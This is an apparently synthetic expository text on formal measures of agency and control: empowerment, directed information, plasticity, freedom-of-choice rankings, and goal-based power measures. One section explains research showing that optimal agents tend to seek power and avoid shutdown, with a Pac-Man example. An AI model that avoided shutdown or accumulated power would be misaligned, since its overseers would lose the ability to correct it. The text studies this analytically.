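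Suppose a worn switch's "off" position always works, but its "on" position lights the lamp only half the time. If the two positions start with equal probabilities, the lamp is on a quarter of the time. Then d(on) is 0.21 and d(off) is 0.42, which gives a first estimate of 0.31 bits. Step 4 multiplies the probability of "on" by 1.15 and that of "off" by 1.33, so after rescaling, the probability of "on" falls from 0.5 to 0.46. Further rounds bring it down to 0.4, where d is 0.32 for both positions. Shifting probability from one to the other would then gain nothing, so the capacity is 0.32 bits.

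The algorithm treats each sequence of actions as a separate option, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. An agent with five actions available at each of ten steps has almost ten million possible sequences. Salge and colleagues describe one shortcut, which keeps only the short sequences that contribute most to empowerment and then extends those from where they end.

### Continuous systems

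If a dial could take any value, and neither it nor the gauge it controls had any noise, a single setting could carry an unlimited number of decimal places, so the capacity would be infinite. To get a useful number, the modeller must decide how finely the system can act and observe.

The simplest approach is to round everything into bins, but this can create false differences in control. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2 and the modeller rounds its position to the nearest whole number. The agent seems to have more control at 1.5 than at 1.0, because one step from 1.5 can take it into a different bin.

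Another approach is to assume that small actions have proportional effects, that the sensors have normally distributed noise, and that the actions have limited average power. With one action and one observation, the capacity is

C = ½ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

A signal 15 times as strong as the noise therefore gives 2 bits, and halving the noise gives 2.48. With several dimensions, a procedure called water-filling divides the available power among them, giving more to those in which actions have a clearer effect. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several agents by treating the others' actions as extra noise. Other agents then reduce an agent's control by a certain amount, whereas theories based on guarantees treat them as opponents who might do anything. When two mechanically coupled agents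 each tried to maximise their own empowerment, they cooperated if they were similar in strength, but otherwise one dominated.

In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) replaced the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm with neural networks that predict a normal distribution over next states. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum, whose empowerment was highest when it stood upright and still.

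In *C-STEP*, Daubt and Redder (2026) redefine empowerment for systems without noise as the logarithm of the volume of the region that the system can reach without a collision. A drone flying fast towards a wall has a smaller region than one hovering in the same place. They trained simulated drones with a reward that combined this volume with progress towards a target. The most cautious version succeeded on 99% of 100 test courses, compared with 82% for a drone trained on progress alone. Their measure is no longer the number of bits a channel can carry. Measuring the region in centimetres instead of metres adds a constant to every value, so only differences between states are meaningful.

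### Why feedback needs a different measure

So far the system has chosen its whole sequence of actions in advance. Most agents respond to what they observe as they go, and mutual information then does not distinguish the agent's influence on its environment from the environment's influence on the agent. Suppose a machine displays heads or tails at each step, after which someone tosses a fair coin. From the second step on, the machine displays the result of the previous toss. Over three steps, its displays and the tosses have 2 bits of mutual information, although the machine has no effect on the coin.

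*Directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two. Write A₁:ᵢ for the first i actions and O₁:ᵢ for the first i observations. The information that flows from actions to observations over n steps is

I(A₁:ₙ → O₁:ₙ) = Σ I(A₁:ᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁:ᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to n

Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation, beyond what the earlier observations already reveal. In the example every term is 0, since nothing helps to predict the next toss. The information that flows from observations to actions is

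I(O₁:ₙ ↪ A₁:ₙ) = Σ I(O₁:ᵢ₋₁; Aᵢ | A₁:ᵢ₋₁), for i from 2 to n

The hooked arrow means that each observation can affect only later actions. Here the sum is 2 bits, one for each toss that the machine copied. The two flows always add up to the mutual information, a result known as the conservation law of directed information:

I(A₁:ₙ; O₁:ₙ) = I(A₁:ₙ → O₁:ₙ) + I(O₁:ₙ ↪ A₁:ₙ)

Philippe Capdepuy defined empowerment for systems with feedback as the maximum information flow from actions to observations. The maximum is over policies, which can respond to observations, instead of over fixed action sequences.

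### Plasticity

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, use the flow in the other direction to measure how far a system's observations shape what it does. They call this *plasticity*. They model an agent as a rule λ that gives the probability of each action after any history, and an environment as a rule e that gives the probability of each observation after any history. Leaving aside the exact timing, their definitions are:

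empowerment of a class of agents Λ in e = max over λ in Λ of I(A → O)

plasticity of λ relative to a class of environments 𝓔 = max over e in 𝓔 of I(O → A)

Empowerment is therefore defined for a set of policies in one environment, and plasticity for one policy across a set of environments. If each set has only one member, there is nothing to maximise over, so the two quantities measure the influence that the policy and the environment actually have on each other.

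Abel and colleagues also extend directed information to any two periods of time, so one could measure how much an animal's observations in its first month affect its actions in its tenth. Their version conditions on what happened before the first period, because an earlier event might have caused both the observations and the actions.

Their first main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. The proof relies on the symmetry of the definitions. An agent turns histories into actions and an environment turns histories into observations, so if we swap the names of the two sets of symbols, each fits the definition of the other. The agent's plasticity is the information that flows from observations (O) to actions (A). Since the environment produces O and receives A, the same quantity is the environment's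 empowerment.

For example, suppose the environment is another person. If Alice and Bob play poker, and each observes only the other's moves, Alice's influence on Bob is Bob's responsiveness to Alice. The result also means that no agent, however capable, can have empowerment in an environment that does not respond to its actions.

### The trade-off between plasticity and empowerment

The second main result is an upper limit on the sum of the two quantities for one agent in one environment. Suppose we measure both over the same n steps. By the conservation law, they add up to the mutual information between the actions and the observations, given whatever happened earlier. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either sequence, and n choices from a set of |A| actions have an entropy of at most n log₂ |A|. Therefore

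empowerment + plasticity ≤ n × min(log₂ |A|, log₂ |O|)

where |O| is the number of possible observations. For a period from step a to step b, the paper gives the number of steps as b − a, but its periods include both ends, so it should be b − a + 1. Otherwise the limit for a single step would be zero, even for someone with a perfect switch.

With two actions and two observations, the limit is 1 bit per step. A person who sets a perfect switch at random uses the whole bit for empowerment. Her choices fully determine the lamp's state, so she learns nothing new by observing it. The machine that copies coin tosses is at the other extreme, with no empowerment. Garrabrant's theorem that no fact is both controllable and observable is a similar result, though it doesn't involve probabilities.

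Abel and colleagues illustrate the range between these extremes with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and chance decides whether the light is on. The levers become more reliable from left to right, and the last one controls its light completely. They describe the leftmost room as maximising plasticity and the rightmost as maximising empowerment. The leftmost room only makes high plasticity possible, though, because a mouse that ignores the light has no plasticity.

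An agent can't maximise both its responsiveness to its surroundings and its influence over them at the same time, but this limit forces a trade-off only on a system that is close to it. An animal that could do a thousand different things but nearly always does the same one is far below its limit, so it could become both more responsive and more influential. The limit also applies only when both quantities are measured over the same periods, so an agent can spend the morning learning about its surroundings and the afternoon changing them.

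### A two-sided criterion for agency

Abel and colleagues suggest that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. They present this as speculation and leave a full analysis for later work. The idea is attractive because it needs no utility function and excludes several systems that do not seem to be agents.

For example, suppose a thermostat controls the heater in a room that is either cold or warm each hour. After an hour with the heater on, the room is warm nine times in ten, and after an hour with it off, the room is cold nine times in ten. Draughts and sunshine cause the exceptions. The heater is therefore an unreliable switch with a capacity of 0.53 bits. The thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Its past settings predict most of what it will sense, so its plasticity comes only from the exceptions and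 is 0.47 bits per hour.

| System | Plasticity | Empowerment | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock lying in a field | 0 | 0 | No |
| Machine that tosses its own coin and sets a lamp to match | 0 | 1 bit per toss | No |
| Football fan watching a match on television | Above 0 | 0 | No |
| Thermostat | 0.47 bits per hour | 0.53 bits per hour | Yes |

The rock fails on both counts if its only output is lying still. It might pass if the heat it gives off counts as its output, because sunshine changes how much heat the rock releases, and that heat warms the ground around it.

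The coin-tossing machine has as much control over its lamp as anyone could have, but it fails because nothing it receives affects what it does. Abel and colleagues prove that the same is true of any system that always acts in the same way, follows a fixed schedule or responds only to its own past actions. The robot that always moves right is therefore not an agent, and Kenton and colleagues' test gives the same result.

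The two tests give different results for the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues require a system to change its policy when its actions have different effects, whereas plasticity requires only that its actions depend on what it observes. Suppose an electrician reverses the wiring, so that the heater runs when the thermostat switches to "off" and stops when it switches to "on". A cold room now usually stays cold, but the thermostat's plasticity and empowerment stay exactly the same, because neither measures whether a system's influence serves a goal.

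The thermostat's empowerment in the table is for the set of all policies that could operate the heater. The thermostat's own policy is deterministic, and alone it would have an empowerment of zero. The criterion therefore gives different answers for different sets of policies, and Abel and colleagues don't specify which set to use.

A more serious difficulty follows from their own theorem, which implies that the thermostat and the room each have empowerment equal to the other's plasticity. If both quantities are above zero for the thermostat, they are also above zero for the room, so the room is an agent too. Barandiaran and colleagues added an asymmetry condition to their definition to rule out such results. Someone who prefers the two-sided criterion could accept that agents always come in pairs, or add a further condition to decide which side is the agent.

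The criterion also makes agency depend on chance. Abel and colleagues point out that no agent has plasticity in a deterministic environment, because its own actions determine what it observes. A five-cell robot that checks its position before every move therefore has no plasticity on a dry floor. If its wheels sometimes slip and it tries again when they do, it has some. Comparing several deterministic environments doesn't help, because plasticity across them is the highest value in any one of them, and each value is zero. A robot could therefore behave quite differently in two such worlds and still not count as an agent. Abel and colleagues reply that an agent has nothing to respond to in an environment that could not have been otherwise. They also suggest measuring the effect of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs instead of its actions. An agent that remembers only its last five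 observations may find even a deterministic world unpredictable.

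## Ranking sets of options

In a deterministic world, empowerment ranks situations by how many outcomes a system can bring about and tell apart. Economists and philosophers who study freedom of choice arrived at a similar ranking without information theory. They ask when one set of options gives a person more freedom than another, and usually assume that she can have any option in the set by choosing it.

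The standard approach in economics is to judge a set of options by its best option. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. If only the best option matters, Jill is as well off when engineering is the only career open to her as when she picks it from a wide range. Many people think she has lost something in the first case, and the theories in this section try to explain what she has lost.

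### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms that don't involve preferences. Here A ≽ B means that set A gives at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B that it gives more, and A ~ B that they give the same amount.

1. Any two sets with a single option are equal: {x} ~ {y}.
2. Two options are better than one: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
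3. Adding the same new option to two sets leaves their order unchanged: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}.

Only one transitive ranking satisfies all three: A ≽ B if and only if A has at least as many options as B.

To see why, take four options a, b, c and d. By the first axiom {a} ~ {c}, and adding b to both gives {a, b} ~ {b, c}. The first axiom also gives {b} ~ {d}, and adding c to both gives {b, c} ~ {c, d}. By transitivity, {a, b} ~ {c, d}. All pairs therefore rank equally, and similar steps show that any two larger sets of the same size do too. The second axiom says that {a, b} ≻ {a}, so adding c to both gives {a, b, c} ≻ {a, c}. Since sets of the same size rank equally, any set of three options ranks above any set of two.

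Foster weakened the axioms to find out which one matters most. If they require only that a second option not reduce freedom, the only possible ranking besides counting options makes all sets equal. If, in addition, adding the same new option to two sets can make them equal but can't reverse their order, a ranking can also count options up to some limit, such as five, and ignore any more. None of these rankings depends on what the options are. Foster concludes that the key assumption is the first axiom, which treats all single options alike.

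### Trains, buses and bad options

Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting "naive", and an example shows why. Suppose two commuters can each get to work only by a red train. The first then gains the option of a blue train that is otherwise identical, and the second gains the option of a bus. By the first axiom, having only the blue train offers as much freedom as having only the bus. By the third, the two sets remain equal when the red train is added to each, so the blue train gives the first commuter as much extra freedom as the bus gives the second. The third axiom seems to be at fault, because how much freedom an option adds depends on which options a person already has.

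A defender of counting could treat the two trains as one option, but would then have to decide which differences create a new option, just as someone had to decide whether a lamp should double the number of states the five-cell robot can reach. Counting also can't compare infinite sets, such as all the ways to divide $100 between food and clothes. Economists have measured these by volume, as Daubt and Redder did for the region a drone can reach.

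The economist Amartya Sen objected to the first axiom. Suppose he wants to walk home from the office. In one case he may only hop home on one leg, and in the other he may only walk normally. Sen thought it absurd to say that he has the same effective freedom in both cases. He also rejected the second axiom, because permission to hop adds nothing to the freedom of someone who can already walk. For the same reason, three dismal jobs shouldn't count as much as three good ones. Sen concluded that we can't judge freedom without regard to what people prefer and have reason to value.

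One reply is that how much freedom a person has is different from how much that freedom is worth to her. A man who may only hop and a man who may only walk both have no choice, although the first is worse off. This reply is more convincing for agency than for welfare, since a prisoner who picks one of three bad meals chooses as much as a diner in a good restaurant does. But it doesn't help with the train example, because a commuter who can choose only the colour of his train hardly has more control over his journey than one who has no choice.

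### Diversity and reasonable preferences

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proposed measuring how diverse a set is by the features its options have. Each feature f has a weight w_f, and a set gets the weight once if any of its options has the feature:

diversity of A = Σ w_f, over every feature f that at least one option in A has

Suppose being a train and being a bus each have a weight of 5, and being red and being blue each have a weight of 1. A red train alone scores 6. Adding a blue train raises the score to 7, while adding a red bus raises it to 11, so the second train now adds much less than the bus, as it should.

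Van Hees, in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, and others have objected to rankings by diversity. If the weights reflect which differences people care about, the rankings again depend on preferences. If they don't, Sen's objection still applies. A choice among prison, exile and a ruinous fine is more varied than a choice among three similar good jobs, but few people would say it offers more of the freedom Sen had in mind.

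The economists Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested ranking sets of options using the preferences a reasonable person might have in the agent's position. A new option increases freedom if some reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything already in the set, and otherwise it makes no difference. If only a train is available, adding a bus increases freedom, because some reasonable people prefer buses to trains. Adding a blue train when a red one already runs makes no difference, and neither does adding hopping when walking is already allowed.

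This rule is incompatible with Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom. Under the rule, adding walking to {hop} increases freedom, so {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}, while adding hopping to {walk} changes nothing, so {walk, hop} ~ {walk}. But the first axiom requires {walk} ~ {hop}, and no transitive ranking can satisfy all three. Sen would give up the first axiom. Sugden later questioned the rule about useful additions instead, because an option that is obviously the best may leave a person nothing to think about. Someone who values choice as an exercise of judgement might then prefer the smaller set.

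Foster discusses a more cautious comparison, which uses a collection of preferences that a person might turn out to have. Set A gives at least as much freedom as set B if, for every preference in the collection, the best option in A is at least as good as the best in B. With only one preference in the collection, this is the standard economic approach. With every possible preference, A gives at least as much freedom as B only if it contains everything in B. In between, many pairs of sets can't be ranked, because A is better for some preferences and B for others.

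Someone still has to choose the collection of preferences. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, shows why a person's actual preferences may be a poor choice. In Costella's example, Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer, but after a new government bans medical education, he adapts and comes to prefer farming. Judged by his new preferences, losing the chance to be a doctor has not reduced his freedom. Using reasonable preferences instead could avoid this result, but Costella notes that theorists don't agree on which preferences are reasonable. Deriving them from Bob's own deeper values requires knowing how each value ranks his options, which Bob may not know himself.

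Costella's solution is to keep Bob's actual preferences but use them for a different purpose. On this view, an option can be valuable because rejecting it in favor of another lets a person express what he cares about. After the ban, Bob can no longer turn down medicine, so becoming a farmer expresses less about him than it would have before, even if farming is now what he wants most.

### Kreps's theorem

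Another explanation of why people value options they don't use is that they don't yet know what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied a person who chooses a menu now and will choose one option from it later. Suppose that there are finitely many options, and that the person has a complete and transitive ranking of menus. Kreps's theorem has two further conditions:

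1. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
2. If adding the options in B to menu A makes no difference, then adding them to a larger menu that contains A makes no difference either.

The ranking meets both conditions if and only if it is possible to assign each menu A the value

V(A) = Σ p(s) × max over x in A of u(x, s)

so that better menus have higher values. Here each s is a taste that the person might have later, p(s) is its probability, and u(x, s) is how good option x is for someone with that taste. The sum is over all the possible tastes. A menu is therefore worth the average, over possible tastes, of the best it offers to each.

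For example, a woman booking a restaurant for tomorrow thinks there is a 0.6 chance she will want something spicy and a 0.4 chance she will want something mild.

| Menu | Best value if she wants spicy food | Best value if she wants mild food | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry only | 10 | 2 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 |
| Pasta only | 4 | 8 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6 |
| Curry and pasta | 10 | 8 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2 |

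A diner who is unsure whether she will want spicy food prefers a menu with both curry and pasta to a menu with either dish alone. A single fixed taste couldn't explain this preference, because the full menu would then be exactly as good as her favourite dish by itself. For example, if she were certain to want spicy food and valued curry at 10, the curry menu and the full menu would both be worth 10.

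The second condition rules out rankings in which an option adds nothing to a menu but would add something if the menu were larger. If a person would never prefer plain rice to curry, whatever her future tastes, then adding rice to a menu with curry makes no difference, even if the menu also has pasta. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that this condition is unnecessary if the person is extremely pessimistic about her future tastes instead of averaging over them. Any numerical ranking in which adding options never makes a menu worse can be represented as the ranking of such a person.

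### Redescribing a love of options

Kreps's formula can reproduce the rankings that were meant not to depend on preferences. Suppose there are n options and n equally likely tastes, each of which values a different option at 1 and all the others at 0. The value of a menu is then the number of options in it divided by n, so the formula ranks menus exactly as Pattanaik and Xu do. The formula also reproduces the diversity ranking if each feature corresponds to a taste for anything that has it, with a probability proportional to the feature's weight. Foster notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow's version of the theory can also reduce to counting options when every possible preference is equally likely.

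A defender of expected utility can therefore say that someone who values open options is just maximising utility while unsure what she will want. This account is simpler because it explains the value of options without adding a separate taste for freedom. It also explains why a second train in another colour is worth so little, since hardly anyone expects to care about the colour.

However, the theorem shows only that she ranks menus as if she were uncertain about her tastes. The tastes in the formula are inferred from the ranking alone, so they need not be ones she expects to have. Suppose the woman eats curry every night for ten years but always pays extra for a restaurant that also serves pasta. She may simply like having a choice. The formula can still describe her by assigning her a one-in-a-million chance each night of an enormous craving for pasta, and ten years of eating curry would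 be little evidence against that description.

This is possible because only the product of probability and utility affects the ranking. In the restaurant example, every menu would keep its value if we made the two tastes equally likely, raised the spicy values from 10 and 4 to 12 and 4.8, and lowered the mild values from 2 and 8 to 1.6 and 6.4. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, observes that existing representations can't separate tastes from beliefs about them. He proposes to recover the beliefs from how a person's choice of menu changes with information she receives. Nehring (1999) adds structure by combining Kreps's idea with Savage's theory, so that the agent chooses among acts that lead to different menus depending on how the world turns out.

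Uncertainty about what will be available can also make a larger menu worth more. If the woman is sure to want curry but the kitchen runs out of it one night in five, the curry menu is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8, assuming that going without dinner is worth 0. Adding pasta, which never runs out, raises this to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4, or 8.8. She values the pasta as insurance. An observer who sees only which menus she prefers might not be able to tell whether she wants insurance, is unsure what she will feel like eating, or values choice for its own sake.

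Kreps's theorem makes it hard to use people's choices of menus as evidence that options matter apart from preference, but it doesn't refute that claim. The claim is easiest to defend when one set contains another. Someone who can order curry or pasta has more options than someone who can order only curry, whatever either of them wants. If neither set contains the other, a ranking has to weigh their options, and counting them gives each the same weight, which is also a choice. Foster calls the ranking by containment severely incomplete and counting profoundly arbitrary.

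Having options is also different from valuing them. Under Kreps's first condition, a larger menu is never worse, but a man on a diet may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve cake. His ranking violates the condition, so no choice of p and u can represent it. He would still have more options at the restaurant that serves cake. An account that defines agency by what a system can bring about relies only on which options are available, so it doesn't have to show that anyone wants more control.

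### Opportunity and control over choosing

*Preferences versus opportunities* (Fumagalli, 2022) discusses proposals to base welfare economics on people's opportunities instead of their preferences. According to the best-known proposal, Sugden's *opportunity criterion*, having more opportunity is always in a person's interest. An opportunity is something a person can bring about if she chooses.

Sugden starts from evidence that people's preferences are unstable and depend on context. Economists who want to satisfy preferences then have to decide which are the true ones, and he doubts that they can. More opportunity lets a person satisfy whatever preferences she has. This argument resembles Kreps's, but it doesn't require her to have a stable set of possible tastes with probabilities attached. She only needs to be what Sugden calls a responsible agent, who treats her past, present and future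 actions as her own. If the man on a diet goes to the restaurant with cake and orders some, Sugden would regard the decision as the man's own and conclude that the extra opportunity did him no harm.

The dieter might disagree, and critics of Sugden argue more broadly that extra options can overwhelm people, hide good options among bad ones, or make one option look better by putting a worse one beside it. A person may then have more opportunities but feel less in control of what she chooses. Sugden's criterion compares the options available to her and largely leaves out how she chooses among them.

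Sen distinguishes the *opportunity aspect* of freedom from the *process aspect*. The first is what a person can achieve, and the second includes whether she chooses for herself and whether others interfere. Foster illustrates the difference with three ways Jill might become a teacher. Society might have removed engineering from her options because she is a woman, a local chieftain might have pressed her to adopt his preferences, or an official might have made the choice for her. Each is objectionable even if she would have chosen teaching anyway. An option set records only the first kind of interference. In the second case, every career may still be open to her, and in the third, she might get the career she wants without doing anything to bring it about.

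The two aspects can also conflict. Sen observes that someone can have more direct control over the levers and yet be less able to bring about what she values. A passenger who takes over from a skilled pilot controls more of the plane's movements but is less likely to reach the right airport. Whether she has gained control depends on whether we mean control over the movements or over the destination.

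Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI system that does what people intend can still reduce their agency, because it can also change what they intend, through a process like the chieftain's pressure on Jill. In their example, a system that helps someone choose gradually removes possibilities from her consideration until she nearly always picks the same one. She might still be able to choose any of the others, so neither counting her options nor measuring their diversity would reveal the change.

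## Whether control can be measured without naming goals

Counting a person's options ignores what the options are good for, while ranking them by her own preferences makes her freedom depend on what she happens to want. A middle position is to list many goals that an agent might have, measure how well the agent could attain each one, and combine the results, without assuming that the agent holds any of those goals.

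Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, explain why a measure of control might need goals. A farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry, so influence over things is not enough. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably. They define a goal as a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. A rock fails the definition of control because it sets no goals. It would fail even if it somehow wanted to lie still, since that is a foregone conclusion. The measures below start from a list of goals, so they cover only whether an agent can achieve goals and leave out whether it could have set them.

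### The value of the best policy, averaged over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent each goal as a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state, and choose a probability distribution 𝒟 over reward functions. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

POWER_𝒟(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E_{R∼𝒟} [ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

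Here V*_R(s, γ) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can collect from state s, where a reward t steps away counts γᵗ as much as an immediate one. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't change. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward for each of the robot's five cells is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The highest of k such numbers is k/(k + 1) on average, which gives the robot's POWER at the two extremes of patience:

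| Starting cell | γ close to 0 | γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 3/4 | 5/6 |
| 5 (the trap) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With γ close to 0, only the next step matters, and the robot has a choice of two cells when it starts in cell 1 and three when it starts in any of cells 2 to 4. With γ close to 1, it can go to the best of the five cells and stay there, and travel time hardly matters. As with reachable sets, only the trap looks worse once the robot has enough time.

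POWER has the same form as Kreps's representation of a preference for flexibility. Each policy is an option on the menu, each reward function is a taste the agent might have, and POWER is the value of the best option for each taste, averaged over the tastes. But Kreps inferred the tastes from a person's ranking of menus, while Turner and colleagues choose the tastes first and derive the ranking from them. Choosing different tastes can reverse the ranking. For example, if the only reward function in the distribution rewards being in cell 5, no cell has more POWER than the trap.

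### Why most goals favour open options

Turner and colleagues address the concern that claims about power seem arbitrary because they depend on 𝒟. They ask what holds for most ways of assigning rewards to states. Suppose the robot starts in cell 3 and its five cells have five different rewards, which can be assigned in 120 ways. A robot that maximises its long-run average reward goes to the best cell and stays there. The trap is the best cell in 24 assignments, so in the other 96 the robot should never enter it. Each of the other cells is also best in only 24 assignments, but the robot can pass through them on its way elsewhere.

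One of their theorems compares two actions at a fork, say left and right, under two conditions:

1. The futures available on the right include a copy of those available on the left. This means that swapping certain states in pairs turns every pattern of visits the agent could produce by going left into one it could produce by going right.
2. The agent can reach the states beyond the fork only by going left or right there.

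For any reward function and every γ, going right is optimal under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards among the states as going left is. If going left is strictly better under some arrangement, swapping the rewards within each pair of states lets the agent gain on the right everything it could have gained on the left, so going right becomes strictly better. Every arrangement that favours left therefore has a counterpart that favours right. If the agent also can't return to the fork after going left, the same method shows that going right usually leads to more POWER.

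Exact copies are rare, so another theorem covers only agents that maximise their long-run average reward and compares the places where they could end up. It applies to the robot's trap and to shutdown. If shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, and the agent could instead stay in any of several others, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, with the same rules but an arbitrary reward function in place of the usual score. Avoiding the ghosts still tends to be optimal, because a living player can reach thousands of outcomes, while a dead one can reach only the "game over" screen.

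These theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent observes completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, but they expect their main conclusions to generalise. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results to many other decision procedures, provided that changing their settings can redirect them to different targets.

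A more serious objection is that "most" gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but engineers don't pick rewards at random. If they want the robot to use the charger in cell 5, they will choose one of the 24 assignments that send it into the trap. Turner and colleagues also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect power-seeking from a system whose goals are unknown, but predicting what a particular system will do requires evidence about which goals its training is likely to produce.

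Seeking POWER can also be suboptimal for most reward functions. POWER is an average over them, so large gains for a few can outweigh small losses for most.

Goals that nobody holds can still be useful. Turner's method of *attainable utility preservation* rewards an agent for finishing its task but penalises it for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. Such a penalty could discourage a factory robot with the wrong goal from breaking expensive equipment before engineers correct it. In small grid worlds, the method made agents cautious but still effective, even when Turner generated the other goals at random. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals may also preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

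### Adding up what an agent could attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace rewards with goals that a person either reaches or does not. They want an AI system to be able to protect people's power without knowing what each person wants, because people's goals change and their behaviour doesn't fully reveal them. A goal g is a set of states. The person's *attainment* of g from state s is

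C_g(s) = 1 if s is in g

C_g(s) = 0 if s is outside g and nothing more can happen

C_g(s) = γ E[C_g(s′)] otherwise

Without the discount γ, this is the probability that she would reach the goal if she pursued it. The expectation relies on a model of how she would behave with that goal, including her mistakes, whereas POWER assumes the best possible policy. Her power is then

power(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ, where the sum is over all goals g and ζ is greater than 1.

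Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven axioms in four steps:

1. The labels of the goals don't matter, better attainment of any goal means more power, goals she can't reach add nothing, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them gives more power. Power must then depend on a sum with one term f(C_g) for each goal.
2. Moving some attainment from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. The function f must then curve upwards.
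3. Discounting every goal by the same factor doesn't change which of two situations gives more power. This makes f proportional to C^ζ.
4. The powers from two unrelated activities add up. This requires the logarithm. Someone who can choose among three lunches and, separately, between two films has log₂ 3 + log₂ 2 = log₂ 6 bits.

The condition about labels resembles Pattanaik and Xu's axiom that all single options are equal. Sen's objection to that axiom applies here too, because under both, being able only to hop home counts for as much as being able only to walk home.

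A separate set of axioms covers attainment. The axioms allow several formulas, and Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest. Their proof applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to attainment instead of preference, so this measure of control shares some of its mathematics with expected utility.

They suggest setting ζ to 2, which we can illustrate with two goals, having a lamp on and having it off:

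| Situation | Attainment of "on" | Attainment of "off" | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switch always works | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The switch fails one time in ten | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| The lamp is on whatever she does | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin toss decides | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The scores for complete control by the person and complete control by chance are then equally far from zero. If ζ were 1, the last two rows would both score 0. Heitzig and Potham normally require the current state to be part of some goal, which prevents negative scores, but they drop that requirement for examples like this one.

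In the five-cell example, suppose each cell is a goal and the robot has two moves, with no discounting. From cell 3 it can attain all five goals with certainty, so its power is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, which is also its empowerment. The two measures also agree in the other cells, because each is the logarithm of the number of cells the robot can reach. The choice of ζ has no effect because every attainment is 0 or 1.

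Power and empowerment differ when the wheels slip. If they slip one time in ten, the robot with one move from cell 3 has log₂(0.81 + 0.81 + 1), or 1.39 bits, of power and 1.26 bits of empowerment. If they slip nine times in ten, it has 0.03 bits of power and 0.11 bits of empowerment.

The measures differ even more for people who make mistakes. Suppose a woman is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as to pick any particular wrong one. With 19 options, she gets what she wants 53% of the time, and her power is 2.40 bits. With 100 options, she gets it 17% of the time, and her power falls to 1.50 bits. Empowerment would rise from 4.25 to 6.64 bits because it ignores how well she chooses. Attainment, unlike a simple count of options, can therefore represent the complaint that too many options overwhelm people.

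### From attainment to empowerment

Attainment and empowerment can differ completely, even though their agreement in the row of cells suggests that they might measure the same thing. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves this, and also proves that one limits the other.

They imagine a person who pursues one of N goals for T steps, while a robot that doesn't know her goal controls part of the environment. An observer, who starts out thinking that all N goals are equally likely, watches the sequence of states. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between the goal and that sequence, or how much the observer learns about what she was trying to do. If G is her goal, A her actions and S the sequence of states, then

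B ≤ I(G; S) ≤ I(A → S) ≤ empowerment

The second quantity is goal revelation and the third is the directed information from her actions to the states. Empowerment here allows her to respond to what she observes and counts the whole sequence of states, not only the last one. B is a minimum that depends on her power in Heitzig and Potham's sense:

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2^power / N

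Here h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e, and B is 0 if her power is 0 or less. Each inequality has a short explanation:

1. Suppose no sequence of states satisfies two goals. The observer can then guess that her goal was whichever one she ended up satisfying. This guess is right at least as often as she attains her goals, so it is wrong with a probability of at most e. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain someone can be about a thing they usually guess correctly.
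2. Her goal can affect the states only through her actions, so the states can't reveal more about the goal than flows into them from the actions.
3. Empowerment is the maximum flow over all possible ways of behaving, and her actual behaviour is one of them.

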